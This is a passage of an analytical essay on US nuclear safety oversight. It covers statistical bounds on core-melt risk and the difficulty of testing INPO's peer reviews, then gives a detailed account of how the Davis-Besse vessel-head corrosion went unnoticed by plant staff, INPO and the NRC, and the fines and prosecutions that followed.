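No American power reactor has had a core melt since Three Mile Island. Because core melts are so rare, this is weaker evidence that INPO works than it seems, though people often cite it.

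Suppose that every reactor has the same probability r of a core melt each year and that accidents happen independently. The probability of no core melts in N reactor-years is then approximately e^(−rN), which falls below 5 per cent when rN is more than about 3. Observing no core melts in N reactor-years therefore gives a 95 per cent upper bound on r of about 3/N.

The NRC's report on radiation doses lists the number of operating reactors in each year from 2014 to 2024. These numbers add up to 1,056 reactor-years, which gives an upper bound on the core melt rate of about one in 350 reactor-years. The fleet was somewhat larger in the 1990s and smaller in the early 1980s, so the total since Three Mile Island is roughly 4,500 reactor-years, which lowers the bound to about one in 1,500.

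In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals that, as Blandford and May explain, compare the risk from nuclear plants with other risks people face. The NRC also uses a simpler benchmark of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years. The upper bound from the clean record is almost seven times as high. To bring it down to the benchmark, American plants would need 30,000 reactor-years in total without a core melt. With 95 reactors, that would take about another 270 years.

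The record is not even strong evidence that the risk has fallen. American plants had operated for roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, out of about 5,000 in total. If the risk had stayed the same, a single core melt would still have had about a one in ten chance of happening in the first 500.

The risk may be well below the upper bound. Engineers also estimate it from how often pumps, valves and other components fail, and the fall in scrams is a good reason to think that some kinds of accident have become less likely. But these estimates depend on what the engineers know about the plant, so they can miss damage that nobody has noticed.

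### The missing comparison

To isolate INPO's effect, a researcher would need to compare plants that had peer reviews with similar plants that didn't. Both groups would need to have the same regulator and perform equally well to begin with. Every operator in the United States has belonged to INPO, which helped INPO put pressure on weak plants but left no unreviewed plants for comparison.

WANO's early reviews might provide a substitute, because they reached different plants at different times between 1992 and 2010. A researcher could compare plants that had just received their first review with plants still waiting for one. The International Atomic Energy Agency has monthly reliability records for most of the world's reactors, which it let Benson use. The main problem is that reviews were voluntary until 2006, so managers who were confident, or who knew they were in trouble, may have invited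 reviewers early. Many countries in Eastern Europe were also reforming their regulators and electricity markets during those years.

INPO could use its own records to better test whether peer review improves performance. Two plants near the border between a 2 and a 3 may be almost identical, but the one graded 3 gets more attention. If plants that narrowly missed a 2 usually improved faster than those that narrowly earned one, the extra attention would probably be the reason. INPO could also choose at random which of its average plants receive an additional visit. Either study would measure the value of more peer review rather than of having it at all, but no one outside INPO knows even that now.

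INPO has little incentive to publish such a study. Its members already believe in the reviews, and a disappointing result could weaken its authority over them. INPO would also find it hard to justify withholding reviews entirely from some plants, since it thinks the reviews prevent accidents.

The new reactor companies may soon run the first American plants without INPO's reviews. These plants would make a poor comparison group, because their reactors are smaller and use different designs, and because the companies will have chosen whether to join. There will also be too few of them for years. If a dozen such reactors ran for a decade without a core melt, the upper bound on each reactor's yearly risk would still be one in 40.

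## How the Davis-Besse corrosion grew and what the plant's own checks did

For several years nobody at Davis-Besse knew that acid was dissolving the vessel head, although staff kept recording signs of it. The NRC and FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), which ran the plant, both published long investigations, so outsiders can follow what the staff saw and how they misread it.

### The cavity

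The plant shut down for a refuelling outage on February 16, 2002. Operators of similar reactors had recently found cracked nozzles, and the NRC had asked plants to look for more. At Davis-Besse, ultrasound revealed cracks in 5 of the 69 nozzles. On March 5, a crew was machining out the damaged part of nozzle 3, near the centre of the head, when the machine unexpectedly turned by 15 degrees. The nozzle, which more than six inches of solid steel should have held upright, had tipped against its neighbour.

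Workers washed away the boric acid deposits with hot water and saw a cavity beside the nozzle. It had a surface area of 20 to 30 square inches, according to the NRC staff's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed that September. The acid had gone through all 6.63 inches of carbon steel and left only the stainless steel lining. An NRC inspection team that went to the plant on March 12 reported that the lining there was 0.24 to 0.38 inches thick and had bulged about an eighth of an inch into the cavity (NRC, 2002).

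The lining's designers never meant it to hold back the coolant, which is at a pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch. At that pressure, 20 square inches of bare lining would have borne a force of 43,000 pounds. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost coolant through the hole and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems. The NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014) counts the event among the most serious in the history of US nuclear safety. FENOC's analysis suggested that the head would have held in the condition workers found it in, but the cavity would presumably have kept widening if the plant had kept running.

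### How the acid dissolved the steel

FENOC's *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002), the company's technical report on the causes, reconstructs what happened. The nozzles are made of Alloy 600, a nickel alloy that resists ordinary corrosion but can slowly crack under tension in hot reactor water. The weld joining each nozzle to the underside of the head creates this tension because it shrinks as it cools and pulls the nozzle wall outwards. The head at Davis-Besse also ran slightly hotter than those of similar reactors, and nozzle 3 came from a batch of metal that had also cracked at the Oconee plant.

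FENOC inferred from the deposits and other signs that coolant first leaked through the crack between 1994 and 1996. Such cracks grow by about 4 millimetres a year, and the nozzle wall was 16 millimetres thick, so the crack probably started around 1990.

Leaks like this do little harm at first. The boric acid in the coolant is too dilute to be very corrosive. Almost half of the escaping water turns to steam as its pressure drops, and the hot metal boils off the rest. This leaves a small ring of white crystals around the nozzle, which engineers compare to popcorn. At Oconee, a leak typically left less than a cubic inch of crystals.

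At nozzle 3, the crack kept growing and the leak grew with it. The escaping water cooled the steel around the nozzle as it evaporated, until the steel was cool enough for some of the water to stay liquid. As this liquid boiled, the acid stayed behind and became much more concentrated. The gap around the nozzle had also widened enough to let in air, and the oxygen sped up the corrosion. The acid ran down the slope of the head and ate through the steel to the lining.

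FENOC estimated that by late 2001 the nozzles were leaking 0.04 to 0.2 gallons a minute, thousands of times more than a typical leaking nozzle elsewhere. It put the cavity's length at about 8 inches. Most of the corrosion seemed to have taken place over four years, so the cavity lengthened by an average of about 2 inches a year. If the rate had risen steadily from zero, it would have reached 4 inches a year by the end. The corrosion removed about 35 pounds of steel.

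FENOC called this sequence "at best, a likely construction", because nobody had measured the conditions around the nozzle while the reactor was running. The sequence has some support from nozzle 2, where workers found a much smaller hollow, about three-eighths of an inch deep, that looked like an earlier stage of the same process.

### Why dry deposits seemed harmless

The plant's engineers knew that boric acid could corrode steel, but they thought the head was too hot for that. At more than 300 degrees Celsius, they reasoned, any water would boil away at once, and dry crystals hardly affect steel. They had data to support this. In a 1988 letter to operators, the NRC had cited corrosion rates of no more than 0.019 inches a year at 260 degrees, but up to 4.8 inches a year at lower temperatures.

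The low figure applied only while the metal stayed hot and dry, and a large enough leak would cool and wet it. Tests that imitated a leaking nozzle had produced corrosion of about 4 inches a year, according to the NRC task force. Corrosion that fast could happen with a leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly. Some NRC staff knew about these tests, but most did not.

The companies that owned Babcock & Wilcox reactors had made a much more reassuring estimate in 1993. They assumed that the head would lose 1.07 cubic inches of steel a year to a leaking nozzle, and concluded that a plant could run for at least six years before the head no longer met the engineering code. At that rate, the 125 cubic inches missing at Davis-Besse would have taken more than a century to dissolve. The NRC inspection team found that the estimate was based on tests of a mock-up of a different component.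 The published test results included a warning that the rate would probably increase as the corrosion went deeper.

The owners had also assumed that plants would notice boric acid deposits long before a leak did serious damage. This was reasonable, because deposits can reveal leaks that instruments can't. A leak of a thousandth of a gallon a minute would be lost in the normal variation of a plant's leakage figures, but it would leave about 15 pounds of crystals in a year. The method works only if the head starts clean and inspectors can see all of it, and neither was true at Davis-Besse.

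### The signs from 1996 to 2002

Besides looking at the head during outages, the staff had three ways to notice a leak while the reactor was running. They calculated unidentified leakage, the amount of coolant disappearing without a known cause. Radiation monitors drew air from the containment building through filters to detect escaped coolant. The building's large air coolers also collected boric acid from the air and had to be cleaned when it clogged them.

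The NRC task force, the NRC inspection team and FENOC recorded these signs between them. The flanges in the table are the bolted joints that connect the nozzles to the control rod drives above the head.

| Date | What the staff saw |
| --- | --- |
| April 1996 | Mostly white deposits on the head, with some red-brown ones; only 50 to 60% of the head visible; no leaking flanges |
| Until October 1998 | Unidentified leakage normally below 0.1 gallons a minute; monthly filter changes |
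| Spring 1998 | More deposits, many of them red-brown, some in fist-sized lumps; one slightly leaking flange |
| October 1998 to May 1999 | Leakage up to 0.8 gallons a minute; 17 air cooler cleanings; filter changes weekly, then sometimes daily |
| May to July 1999 | Leakage down to between 0.15 and 0.25 gallons a minute; brown material on the filters; two more cleanings, with rust-coloured deposits |
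| November 1999 | Laboratory confirmation of iron oxide on the filters, some of which lasted only a day or two |
| April 2000 | Red-brown deposits like lava, more than an inch thick; five flanges recorded as leaking |
| June 2000 to May 2001 | Nine more air cooler cleanings, 28 in all since November 1998 |
| February 2002 | About 900 pounds of deposits on the head; no leaking flanges |

### How the plant explained each sign

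The leakage never exceeded the legal limit of 1 gallon a minute, and at first the staff had a good explanation for it. In October 1998, they had altered the piping of the pressuriser's safety valves, which let any leakage from the valves escape into the containment. They shut the plant down the following May to correct this, and the leakage dropped, but not to its old level. They decided that the rest was probably coming from the flanges and noted that the total was close to the industry average.

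That comparison was misleading because the limit applied only to leaks of unknown origin. The plant's licence allowed no leakage at all through the metal of the reactor vessel or its nozzles, and required an immediate shutdown if the staff found any. The staff therefore needed to know where the coolant was leaking from as well as how much was leaking.

The staff also blamed the safety valves for clogging the air coolers. The NRC task force doubted this, because the valves release steam from the top of the pressuriser, and steam carries much less boric acid than liquid coolant does. When the deposits on the coolers turned rust-coloured, the staff attributed the colour to rust on the coolers. The coolers had also clogged in 1992, when a vent pipe joint was leaking. The company left that leak for about a year because it expected little corrosion, and by the time of the repair the acid had eaten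 more than an inch into the steel. After the repair, the coolers did not need deposits cleaned off them for several years, so the staff had good reason to treat clogged coolers as a symptom of a coolant leak.

Cleaning became routine. As soon as one cleaning ended, the engineer in charge filed the request for the next, and technicians planned other jobs inside the containment around the cleanings.

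The staff had to do even more work on the radiation monitors. They moved the points where the monitors sampled the air, installed large filters in the building to catch the rust and eventually removed the iodine cartridges, which caused many of the alarms. FENOC also persuaded the NRC to relax the rule on how many monitors had to be working. The monitors were there to detect leaking coolant, and their clogged filters were evidence of a leak. But when the NRC task force examined three internal reports on the problem, it found that none mentioned that coolant might be leaking through the reactor's own metal.

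Plant engineers thought the iron oxide came from rusting coolers, pipes or electrical conduits. But the outside laboratory that analysed it told the plant that the particles were so fine they had probably come from a very small steam leak, and did not seem to come from the general corrosion of bare metal in the building. Several searches of the containment failed to find the source.

As for the deposits on the head, the staff again blamed the flanges, which had leaked for much of the plant's life, and said the red-brown colour came from age. But the flanges are stainless steel, so their leaks normally leave white or pale deposits. The plant's own procedure included a warning that rust-stained boric acid was a likely sign of corrosion. The deposits also kept growing between 1994 and 1998, when the flanges hardly leaked.

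In 2000, the staff found leaking flanges, one of them badly damaged, which made their theory more believable. They also recorded a flange leak at nozzle 3, although the deposits there were only on the underside of the flange. A leaking flange would normally have left deposits on its sides.

Each explanation fitted one sign for a while, but none fitted them all. The safety valves could not explain why the coolers kept clogging after the repair in May 1999. The flanges could not explain the iron, and worse flange leaks in earlier years had not clogged the coolers. A leak that was corroding carbon steel would have explained the acid in the air, the fine iron oxide and the red-brown deposits. The head was the obvious place to look, since many of those deposits were on it and nobody had properly seen its centre.

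The NRC inspection team accepted that the leakage figures alone would not have revealed a cracked nozzle, because they varied too much from day to day. But it thought the plant's staff should have made the connection once they also had the rust on the coolers and filters. The NRC's task force went further and concluded that the staff should have found the damage by the spring of 2000 at the latest, largely because they had just dealt with a smaller version of the same problem.

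### The corroded spray valve

During the 1998 refuelling outage, the staff found that boric acid had badly corroded parts of a leaking valve, which sprays water into the pressuriser to lower its pressure. The valve started leaking again when the plant restarted, and engineers judged the leak acceptable. The plant shut down three times that summer for other reasons, but the staff fitted a device for injecting sealant instead of repairing the leak. They then noticed that some of the nuts holding the valve together were missing.

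In October the staff confirmed that some of the nuts were made of the wrong steel. One was 30 per cent dissolved, another 93 per cent, and a third had gone completely. An engineer described the acid piled up nearby as a "sand dune". The NRC cited the company for a violation in August 1999.

FENOC promised to train its staff about boric acid. The training lasted an hour and included a test question about the colour of the deposits, according to the NRC task force. Only some of the people who later worked on the vessel head took the course, and some of those still did not realise that red-brown deposits meant carbon steel was corroding.

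In May 2001, about a year after the plant had restarted with red-brown deposits still on its vessel head, one of its engineers presented the lessons of the spray valve to an industry workshop. The last slide read, "May your boric acid always be white!" The lessons included that the staff had not recognised red-brown deposits as a sign of major corrosion, had not known how fast the acid could corrode metal and had not removed the acid for every inspection.

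### The cleaning in 2000

The people who inspected the head in April 2000 were astonished by the amount of boric acid on it. On the videotape they talk about "mountains" of it, and at one point the camera got stuck in it. Scraping and vacuuming didn't remove enough, so workers used crowbars and then pressurized hot water.

The plan allowed 30 hours of labour and a radiation dose of 100 millirem. The cleaning took 282 hours and exposed workers to 1,611 millirem, and deposits still covered the centre of the head. The engineer in charge told FENOC's investigators that he was running out of time, because the head was due back on the reactor during the next shift. Outage managers agreed to stop because they thought more cleaning would achieve little and expose workers to more radiation. The NRC task force heard that someone had taken the equipment away after the first day without asking the engineer.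 The completed work order stated that workers had done the job "without deviations", and nobody wrote an evaluation of what the remaining acid might do.

The plant's staff gave the NRC inspection team several reasons for leaving acid on the head, in 2000 and at the two outages before it:

- Nozzles near the edge of the head were more likely to crack than those at the centre.
- Dry boric acid did not corrode the head, and earlier deposits had done no damage.
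- Very little corrosion happened at the temperature of the head.
- A layer of boric acid could protect the steel by keeping water away from it.
- Nozzles cracked with age, and the older Oconee reactors had not yet had serious trouble.

The last reason was fairly good in April 2000, but Oconee's operators began to find leaking nozzles that November. The first was wrong, and the staff didn't know that a study for the NRC had already contradicted it. The other three were valid only if nothing wet the acid from below. A cracked nozzle would wet it, and the deposits made it impossible to check for one.

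### The access openings

Poor access made the head much harder to clean and inspect. A steel structure surrounds the control rod drives, and the only way in was through 18 openings at its base, each 5 by 7 inches. Workers pushed a camera on a pole through them and up the curve of the head, where the gap below the insulation narrowed to about 2 inches. In 1998, the camera's short focus seems to have made the inspectors think they had seen the top when the camera was still one or two nozzles away.

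An engineer proposed cutting larger openings in March 1990. The company cancelled the project in 1992, saying that its cameras were good enough and that workers had cleaned the head successfully at the last three outages. Another engineer proposed the openings again in May 1994. By then, according to the proposal, Davis-Besse was one of only two Babcock & Wilcox plants without them. Managers approved the idea within two months but did not fund it until November 1998, when they scheduled the work for 2002. They later postponed it to the following outage to meet a spending target. The NRC task force counted at least 11 deferrals.

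The company justified the delays by saying that safety did not require the openings and that not every similar plant had them. In 1996, one of its own engineers had already written that limited access kept anyone from fully carrying out the plant's boric acid procedure, and that leftover deposits made it hard to tell a leaking flange from a cracked nozzle. Managers replied that a cracked nozzle would be a significant issue but was unlikely, and that workers should remove as much acid as they could. The plant closed the report almost three years later, partly because it assumed that dry acid would not corrode the head.

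### Fewer engineers

The plant employed 218 engineering staff in 1991 and 123 in 2001, a cut of 44 per cent. After inflation, its engineering budget fell by almost 60 per cent. Eleven of the 21 system engineers, who each looked after particular parts of the plant, had less than three years' experience in the role. From 1995 to 2002, three different engineers were responsible for the reactor coolant system. The coordinator of the boric acid programme also looked after several emergency cooling systems.

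The NRC task force did not study the effects of these cuts in detail, and a smaller staff isn't necessarily worse. But it learned in interviews that employees sometimes didn't report problems because the person who reported one often had to fix it. The turnover also made it harder to notice that the deposits were growing from one outage to the next. An engineer responsible for a different system inspected the head in 1998 and volunteered to do it again in 2000 because the new coolant engineer had never seen it, which let him compare the two inspections. A checklist from April 2000 noted a new leak and recommended a detailed inspection, but nobody completed the checklist.

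### The plant's internal reviewers

Several groups at Davis-Besse were supposed to catch what the engineers and managers missed. One was an independent group of safety engineers that the plant set up after its feedwater system failed in 1985. In August 1999, the group reviewed the search for the coolant leak and judged the plant's response appropriate overall, but found that staff were not following the leakage procedure properly. The NRC task force saw no sign that the review had led to any improvement. The company disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its work to the quality assurance department.

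The quality assurance department audited that year's refuelling outage. Its auditors listed the "aggressive cleaning" of the head among the strengths and praised the engineers for their "noteworthy persistence" in making sure it was thorough. The auditors had read the plant's report on the deposits, which said that an inspection after the cleaning had found no damage. The task force found no evidence that anyone had inspected the centre of the head at that point. The auditors had not looked at the head, watched the cleaning or seen the videotapes. The tape made after the cleaning showed a thick layer of red-brown acid still around the central nozzles.

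The company's nuclear review board, a more senior oversight body, noted in 2001 that a coolant leak was clogging the air coolers, which the staff already knew. Someone also complained to the plant's ombudsman that workers had cleaned so little of the reactor head in 2000, but the ombudsman's office apparently never treated the complaint as a formal concern.

These reviewers mostly checked whether the staff had a process and a plausible explanation, and the Davis-Besse staff usually had both. None of the reviewers seems to have asked for direct evidence that the explanation was right.

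### The company's account of its own failure

FENOC first explained the physical causes in April 2002, with an INPO representative among those who assessed the management decisions. A second team then investigated why staff had overlooked the damage for so long, holding more than 120 interviews and reading about 700 documents. FENOC's *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002), which presented the results in August, blames a focus on production established by managers, combined with doing the minimum to satisfy regulators. Staff had come to assume that a problem wasn't serious until someone proved it was. Senior managers' incentive pay rewarded production more than safety.

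The team examined 22 internal reports on the leakage, the filters, the air coolers and the deposits. The staff had recorded the faults well enough but rated them as minor, so no one had to look for the root cause. Nobody had considered the reports together, and no senior manager had taken charge of the problem.

This was a frank account for a company to publish while seeking permission to restart its plant. FENOC was less critical of the plant's written programmes, which it thought would have prevented the serious damage if people had followed them. The NRC task force, however, considered the boric acid procedure too vague. The procedure did not list the nozzles among the main places to look for leaks until May 2002, and the task force doubted that even a well-run programme of this kind would always catch a leaking nozzle in time.

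FENOC was probably right about its own plant, where the leak had years to grow. If the head had been clean, a ring of white crystals would probably have appeared within one or two operating cycles of the first leak, before much steel had dissolved. But the staff needed the access openings to follow the procedure in full, as the engineer had pointed out in 1996, and only the company's managers could pay for them.

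## Why INPO and the regulator missed it and what they changed

INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors both visited Davis-Besse while acid was dissolving the vessel head. They noticed that coolant was leaking, but neither group found the source. The NRC has described its own mistakes at length, but INPO's evaluations from those years are confidential, so outsiders have to work out what INPO did from a few remarks in other people's documents.

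### What INPO's reviewers noticed

In its September 2002 report, the NRC task force wrote that some "third-party reviews" had noted the plant's long history of leaks and the corroded spray valve but had not put the signs together. It did not name the reviewers. INPO was almost certainly one of them, because the task force had discussed INPO at a meeting that August. The working notes, the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002), contain three entries about it:

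- INPO's rating of the plant had fallen from 1 to 2 within the last few years.
- INPO had noted chronic coolant leaks, but not the boric acid on the head.
- INPO had praised the plant for cleaning its air coolers with a power washer, which helped to keep workers' radiation doses down.

These notes are drafts, and the task force still had to verify some entries. They don't give the dates of INPO's visits. The evaluation that leaked to Public Citizen doesn't help, because it dates from January 1993, before the nozzle started to leak. FENOC did not mention INPO's evaluations when it presented the causes of its failure in August 2002.

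In the notes, the task force listed all three entries under the conclusion that the industry had failed to provide adequate guidance and oversight on nozzle cracks and boric acid. The published report is less critical, perhaps because the NRC's rules discouraged its staff from citing INPO's findings.

The rest is inference. INPO evaluated each plant about every two years, so it probably visited twice between late 1998, when the air coolers began to clog, and the shutdown in February 2002. INPO may have lowered the grade because it had noticed a decline. But a 2 is still a very good grade, which INPO associates with self-criticism and exceptionally reliable equipment. The NRC task force, however, found that Davis-Besse "lacked a self-critical perspective" and had tolerated faulty equipment for years.

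The praise for the power washer is the most revealing of the three entries. INPO's reviewers noticed how well the workers did the job, but apparently not that a plant without a serious leak shouldn't have needed it done so often. NRC inspectors made the same mistake. In 1999 and 2001 they checked the radiation protection of the crews who cleaned the coolers, and once an inspector watched a crew working inside the containment. Neither inspection considered what the deposits implied about the leak. A specialist sent to judge radiation protection can easily miss evidence of a leak, and INPO also divided its evaluations into specialist areas.

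INPO's reviewers had little chance of seeing the damage itself, because insulation covers the vessel head and nobody can get near it while the reactor is running. But after April 2000 they could have asked for the videotapes of the head, which clearly showed the deposits.

### Unused lessons from other plants

The industry had founded INPO so that plants would learn from one another's experience, and other plants had already had problems that Davis-Besse could have learned from. In August 1986, the operator of the Turkey Point plant in Florida found a leak on one of its vessel heads but put off the repair until the following March because it expected hardly any corrosion. Workers then removed about 500 pounds of boric acid and found that it had badly damaged some of the studs that hold the head down. Art Howell, who led the task force, described the case to the NRC's commissioners in January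 2003 and said that many people at Davis-Besse and the NRC had not known about such events, according to a transcript of the briefing (NRC, 2003).

In its 1995 handbook on boric acid corrosion, the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research organisation, had suggested detecting leaks of less than about 0.1 gallons a minute by watching for poor heat transfer in the containment air coolers. It also mentioned high levels of particles in the containment's air as a symptom. Davis-Besse had both problems for years but had not added this advice to its boric acid programme.

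In 1993 the owners' group for Babcock & Wilcox reactors assured the NRC that plants' inspections would reveal a leaking nozzle in time, but the group never checked whether its members inspected their vessel heads properly. Its former chairman told the task force that he had expected each company's representative to ensure this. At Davis-Besse, an engineer complained in March 1994 that the plant might have wrongly closed its record of the commitment. Within two months the plant decided that its existing inspections were good enough and that the NRC had only recommended better ones.

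INPO's teams are supposed to check how plants respond to such lessons. Their conclusions at Davis-Besse aren't public, but the plant's staff were still unaware of the Turkey Point damage in 2002. The NRC looked at the plant's use of operating experience in August 1998 and February 2001 and found no significant problems either time.

The NRC wasn't much better at learning from others. Operators in France had found the first cracked nozzle of this kind in 1991, and by 2002 companies in France, Sweden, Spain and Japan had replaced vessel heads. According to the task force's notes, NRC staff thought the French were overreacting and never asked them for their reasons. The NRC had also cut back its study of operating experience. An office with more than 80 posts had once done this work, and according to the notes only two and a half posts were left.

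### What the NRC's inspectors knew

The NRC's senior resident inspector learned at the start of the April 2000 refuelling outage that there was boric acid on the head. He didn't look into it or tell his supervisor. He later told the task force that he remembered white crystals and no sign of a large amount, but the plant's report on the deposits described about 15 gallons of red-brown material and had photographs attached. He wasn't sure which of the plant's reports he had read. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) includes a photograph of rust and boric acid on the head that, according to its caption, the inspector was shown during the outage.

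He trusted the plant because, the year before, he had carried out the NRC's special inspection of the corroded spray valve on his own and formed a good opinion of the plant's boric acid programme. The NRC never went back to check whether the plant had trained its staff as promised.

Another NRC inspector watched tests of a weld on the vessel head the same week that the plant's staff filmed the deposits. The inspector didn't recall seeing any boric acid.

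The resident inspectors had already described the leakage, the clogged filters or the plant's plans to deal with them in five consecutive inspection reports, covering February to September 1999. They reported that the filters had collected iron oxide and that nobody knew its source, but they did not say what corroding steel somewhere in the containment might mean for safety. In the last report, they noted that the plant would search the building thoroughly during the 2000 outage. As far as the task force could tell, the plant made only its routine inspections, and the NRC did not check whether it had done the search.

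The information also became more favourable as it moved up the agency. The NRC kept a list of issues at each plant, which managers used to assess its performance. Staff made only two entries from the five reports. They praised the plant in one for shutting down early to fix the leak and in the other for its aggressive search for the source of the clogging, but left out the iron oxide.

Something similar had happened in December 1998, when the plant found a leaking valve. An NRC inspector asked whether anyone would check under the insulation for corrosion. The plant then removed the insulation and found a second leak, which extended around three-quarters of a joint. In the summary of its inspection report, the NRC praised the plant's efforts to minimise the leak but did not mention that its own inspector had prompted them.

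The supervisor of the resident inspectors knew about the leak too. For about three years he noted the cooler cleanings and filter changes in his daily logbook. He said he normally raised such matters at the regional office's morning meeting, but most of the senior managers told the task force they didn't remember hearing about them. When he visited the plant and asked about the leak, the staff gave him plausible explanations.

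In February 2001, the NRC sent a team to examine how well Davis-Besse found and fixed its own problems. A typical plant writes thousands of problem reports a year, so the team chose which ones to read from a list of short summaries. The summary of the April 2000 report mentioned "boric acid leakage from the weep holes", the openings at the base of the structure around the head. It left out the colour and amount of the acid, and the team did not choose that report. Nobody at the regional office had suggested looking at the leak.

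The task force thought that someone at the NRC could have worked out the answer by considering the unexplained leak, the corroding steel and the deposits on the head together. The resident inspectors knew about most or all of these by the spring of 2000.

### The good performer

Almost everyone the task force interviewed in the regional office considered Davis-Besse a good performer. The region sent its people to three other sites, Clinton, LaSalle and D.C. Cook, where reactors were shut down for long periods because of poor performance. This was a reasonable way to use scarce inspectors, but it gave the NRC less chance of finding out if it was wrong about Davis-Besse.

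The NRC's staff shortage was worst when the signs of corrosion were clearest. From November 1998 to October 1999, the plant had one resident inspector instead of two. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting Davis-Besse in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 for single-reactor sites in the region. At headquarters, nine project managers handled the plant's licensing between 1990 and 2001, although the NRC wanted each to stay for three to five years. When the NRC relaxed the plant's rules on radiation monitors in November 1999, the project manager didn't know that the monitors' filters kept clogging.

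A new system of performance indicators did not help. From April 2000, leakage at Davis-Besse above 0.5 gallons a minute, half the plant's legal limit, would have triggered an extra inspection. Leakage had reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, before the indicator existed, but it stayed below 0.5 afterwards while the cavity grew.

The NRC introduced a procedure for inspecting boric acid programmes in August 1991 but left its use to the regional offices. They had used it at only 15 reactors by September 17, 2001, when the NRC cancelled it for lack of use. The senior resident hadn't used it for his special inspection of the spray valve. If he had, he would have checked how the plant looked for small leaks, and he might have noticed that the plant's own procedure didn't list the nozzles among the likely places. The NRC had allowed eight hours for the whole inspection, which the task force thought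 was too little.

### The decision to wait until February

In early 2001, inspectors at the Oconee plant found cracks that ran around the nozzles instead of along them. If such a crack grew long enough, the nozzle could break off and leave a hole in the vessel. The NRC asked the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31, 2001, or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until the end of March, when it planned to refuel.

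NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. They argued that looking for deposits wasn't enough to show how badly the nozzles had cracked, and that nobody could verify the company's estimate of the risk without the inspection it wanted to postpone. By the end of November, inspections had found cracked nozzles at every other Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the more dangerous kind of crack at all but one.

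The NRC agreed to a compromise with the company instead of issuing the order. The company would take steps to reduce the risk until February 16, then shut the plant down and test every nozzle. According to the task force's notes, three staff members voted for a shutdown and 10 to 13 voted to let the plant run. In its December 4 letter accepting the new date, the NRC cited information from the company and experience at other plants but did not explain how the staff had weighed them.

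Much of the information the company gave the NRC was wrong. It showed pictures of nozzles free of deposits. It said that boric acid hid some of the other nozzles, but not how much acid there was or that it was red-brown. The task force thought that accurate answers might have led the NRC to find the damage a few months earlier.

The staff also relied on an estimate of the plant's accident risk. They considered the chance that a nozzle would break off during the extra seven weeks, but not the chance that acid had eaten into the head. GAO asked three university professors with experience in nuclear engineering, risk assessment and metallurgy to examine the estimate. The professors found that the NRC hadn't calculated the uncertainty, and thought it would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. GAO concluded that the estimate was too low. Even so, it was above the level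 of risk the NRC generally accepts.

GAO wrote that the NRC's process for deciding to let Davis-Besse keep running "lacks credibility". The agency had no guidance on when to shut a plant down, so it used its guidance on licence changes. It first decided that the plant failed several of the safety tests in that guidance, then let it run without explaining how the plant had come to pass them. The NRC took more than a year to provide a rationale. GAO couldn't tell whether the decision itself was wrong because there were too few records.

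The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, was harsher, concluding in a report of December 30, 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. The commissioners disputed this in a letter of January 8, 2003. At their briefing the following week, Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield said that nobody should read the letter as meaning the Commission did not take Davis-Besse very seriously. The Inspector General published a second report in October 2003, on the NRC's oversight of the plant during the 2000 outage.

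The NRC also rejected two of the five recommendations GAO made in 2004. One was to write guidance specifically for shutdown decisions, and the other was to develop better ways of spotting safety problems early. GAO stood by both recommendations.

The seven weeks probably made little difference to the cavity. If it was lengthening by 4 inches a year, it grew by about half an inch between December 31 and February 16. But the NRC staff didn't know there was a cavity, so this was luck. They had wanted strong evidence before closing the plant, but they would have had to close it to get the best evidence, which was on top of the reactor. The company had little reason to hurry as long as the NRC had to prove the danger.

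### Three checks on the same paperwork

Several groups checked Davis-Besse. If they relied on the same records, they were much more likely to all miss the same fault, which otherwise seems unlikely. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a plant has a serious fault and three reviewers look for it. In one case out of ten, the plant's records make the fault look harmless, and each reviewer misses it 90 per cent of the time. In the other nine, the records are sound, and each reviewer misses it 10 per cent of the time. A single reviewer therefore misses the fault in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of cases.

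Because all three reviewers read the same records, all three miss the fault in 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³, or about 7.4 per cent, of cases. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 0.18³, or about 0.6 per cent, which is less than a twelfth as high. The table shows what happens when the plant adds a fourth reviewer.

| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss the fault |
| --- | --- |
| One | 18% |
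| Three with unrelated mistakes | 0.6% |
| Three who read the same records | 7.4% |
| Four who read the same records | 6.6% |
| Three who read the same records, and one who ignores them and examines the equipment | 1.3% |

The last reviewer in the table misses 18 per cent of faults, the same rate as the others, so the improvement comes entirely from looking at something the others did not.

Several of the checks at Davis-Besse relied on reports. The plant's quality auditors praised the cleaning of the reactor head after reading a report on it. The senior resident inspector relied on the plant's reports of its problems, and the NRC team of February 2001 relied on summaries of those reports. It isn't known what INPO's reviewers read, but INPO depends on plants for most of its data.

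Reviewers can also share a mistaken belief. The plant's engineers, the owners' group and many of the NRC's staff all thought that dry boric acid on a hot vessel head was harmless, so even accurate records might not have alarmed them. INPO and the NRC may also have reinforced each other's good opinion of the plant. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations, and a good grade (1 or 2) would have been unlikely to make them more suspicious.

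In the end, only physical work on the head exposed the damage.

### Fines and prosecutions

The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC approved its restart in March 2004 on the condition that the company hire an outside organisation to assess its operations every year for five years. INPO was already reviewing the plant, so the NRC evidently wanted something more than confidential peer review.

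The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, partly for failing to carry out its boric acid programme. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million in penalties, restitution and community projects, and prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges. According to the NRC, the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC in the autumn of 2001.

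A grand jury also indicted three men for concealing information and making false statements. Jurors convicted two and acquitted the third. Both convicted men received three years' probation, with fines of $7,500 and $4,500. An appeals court upheld their convictions in 2010.

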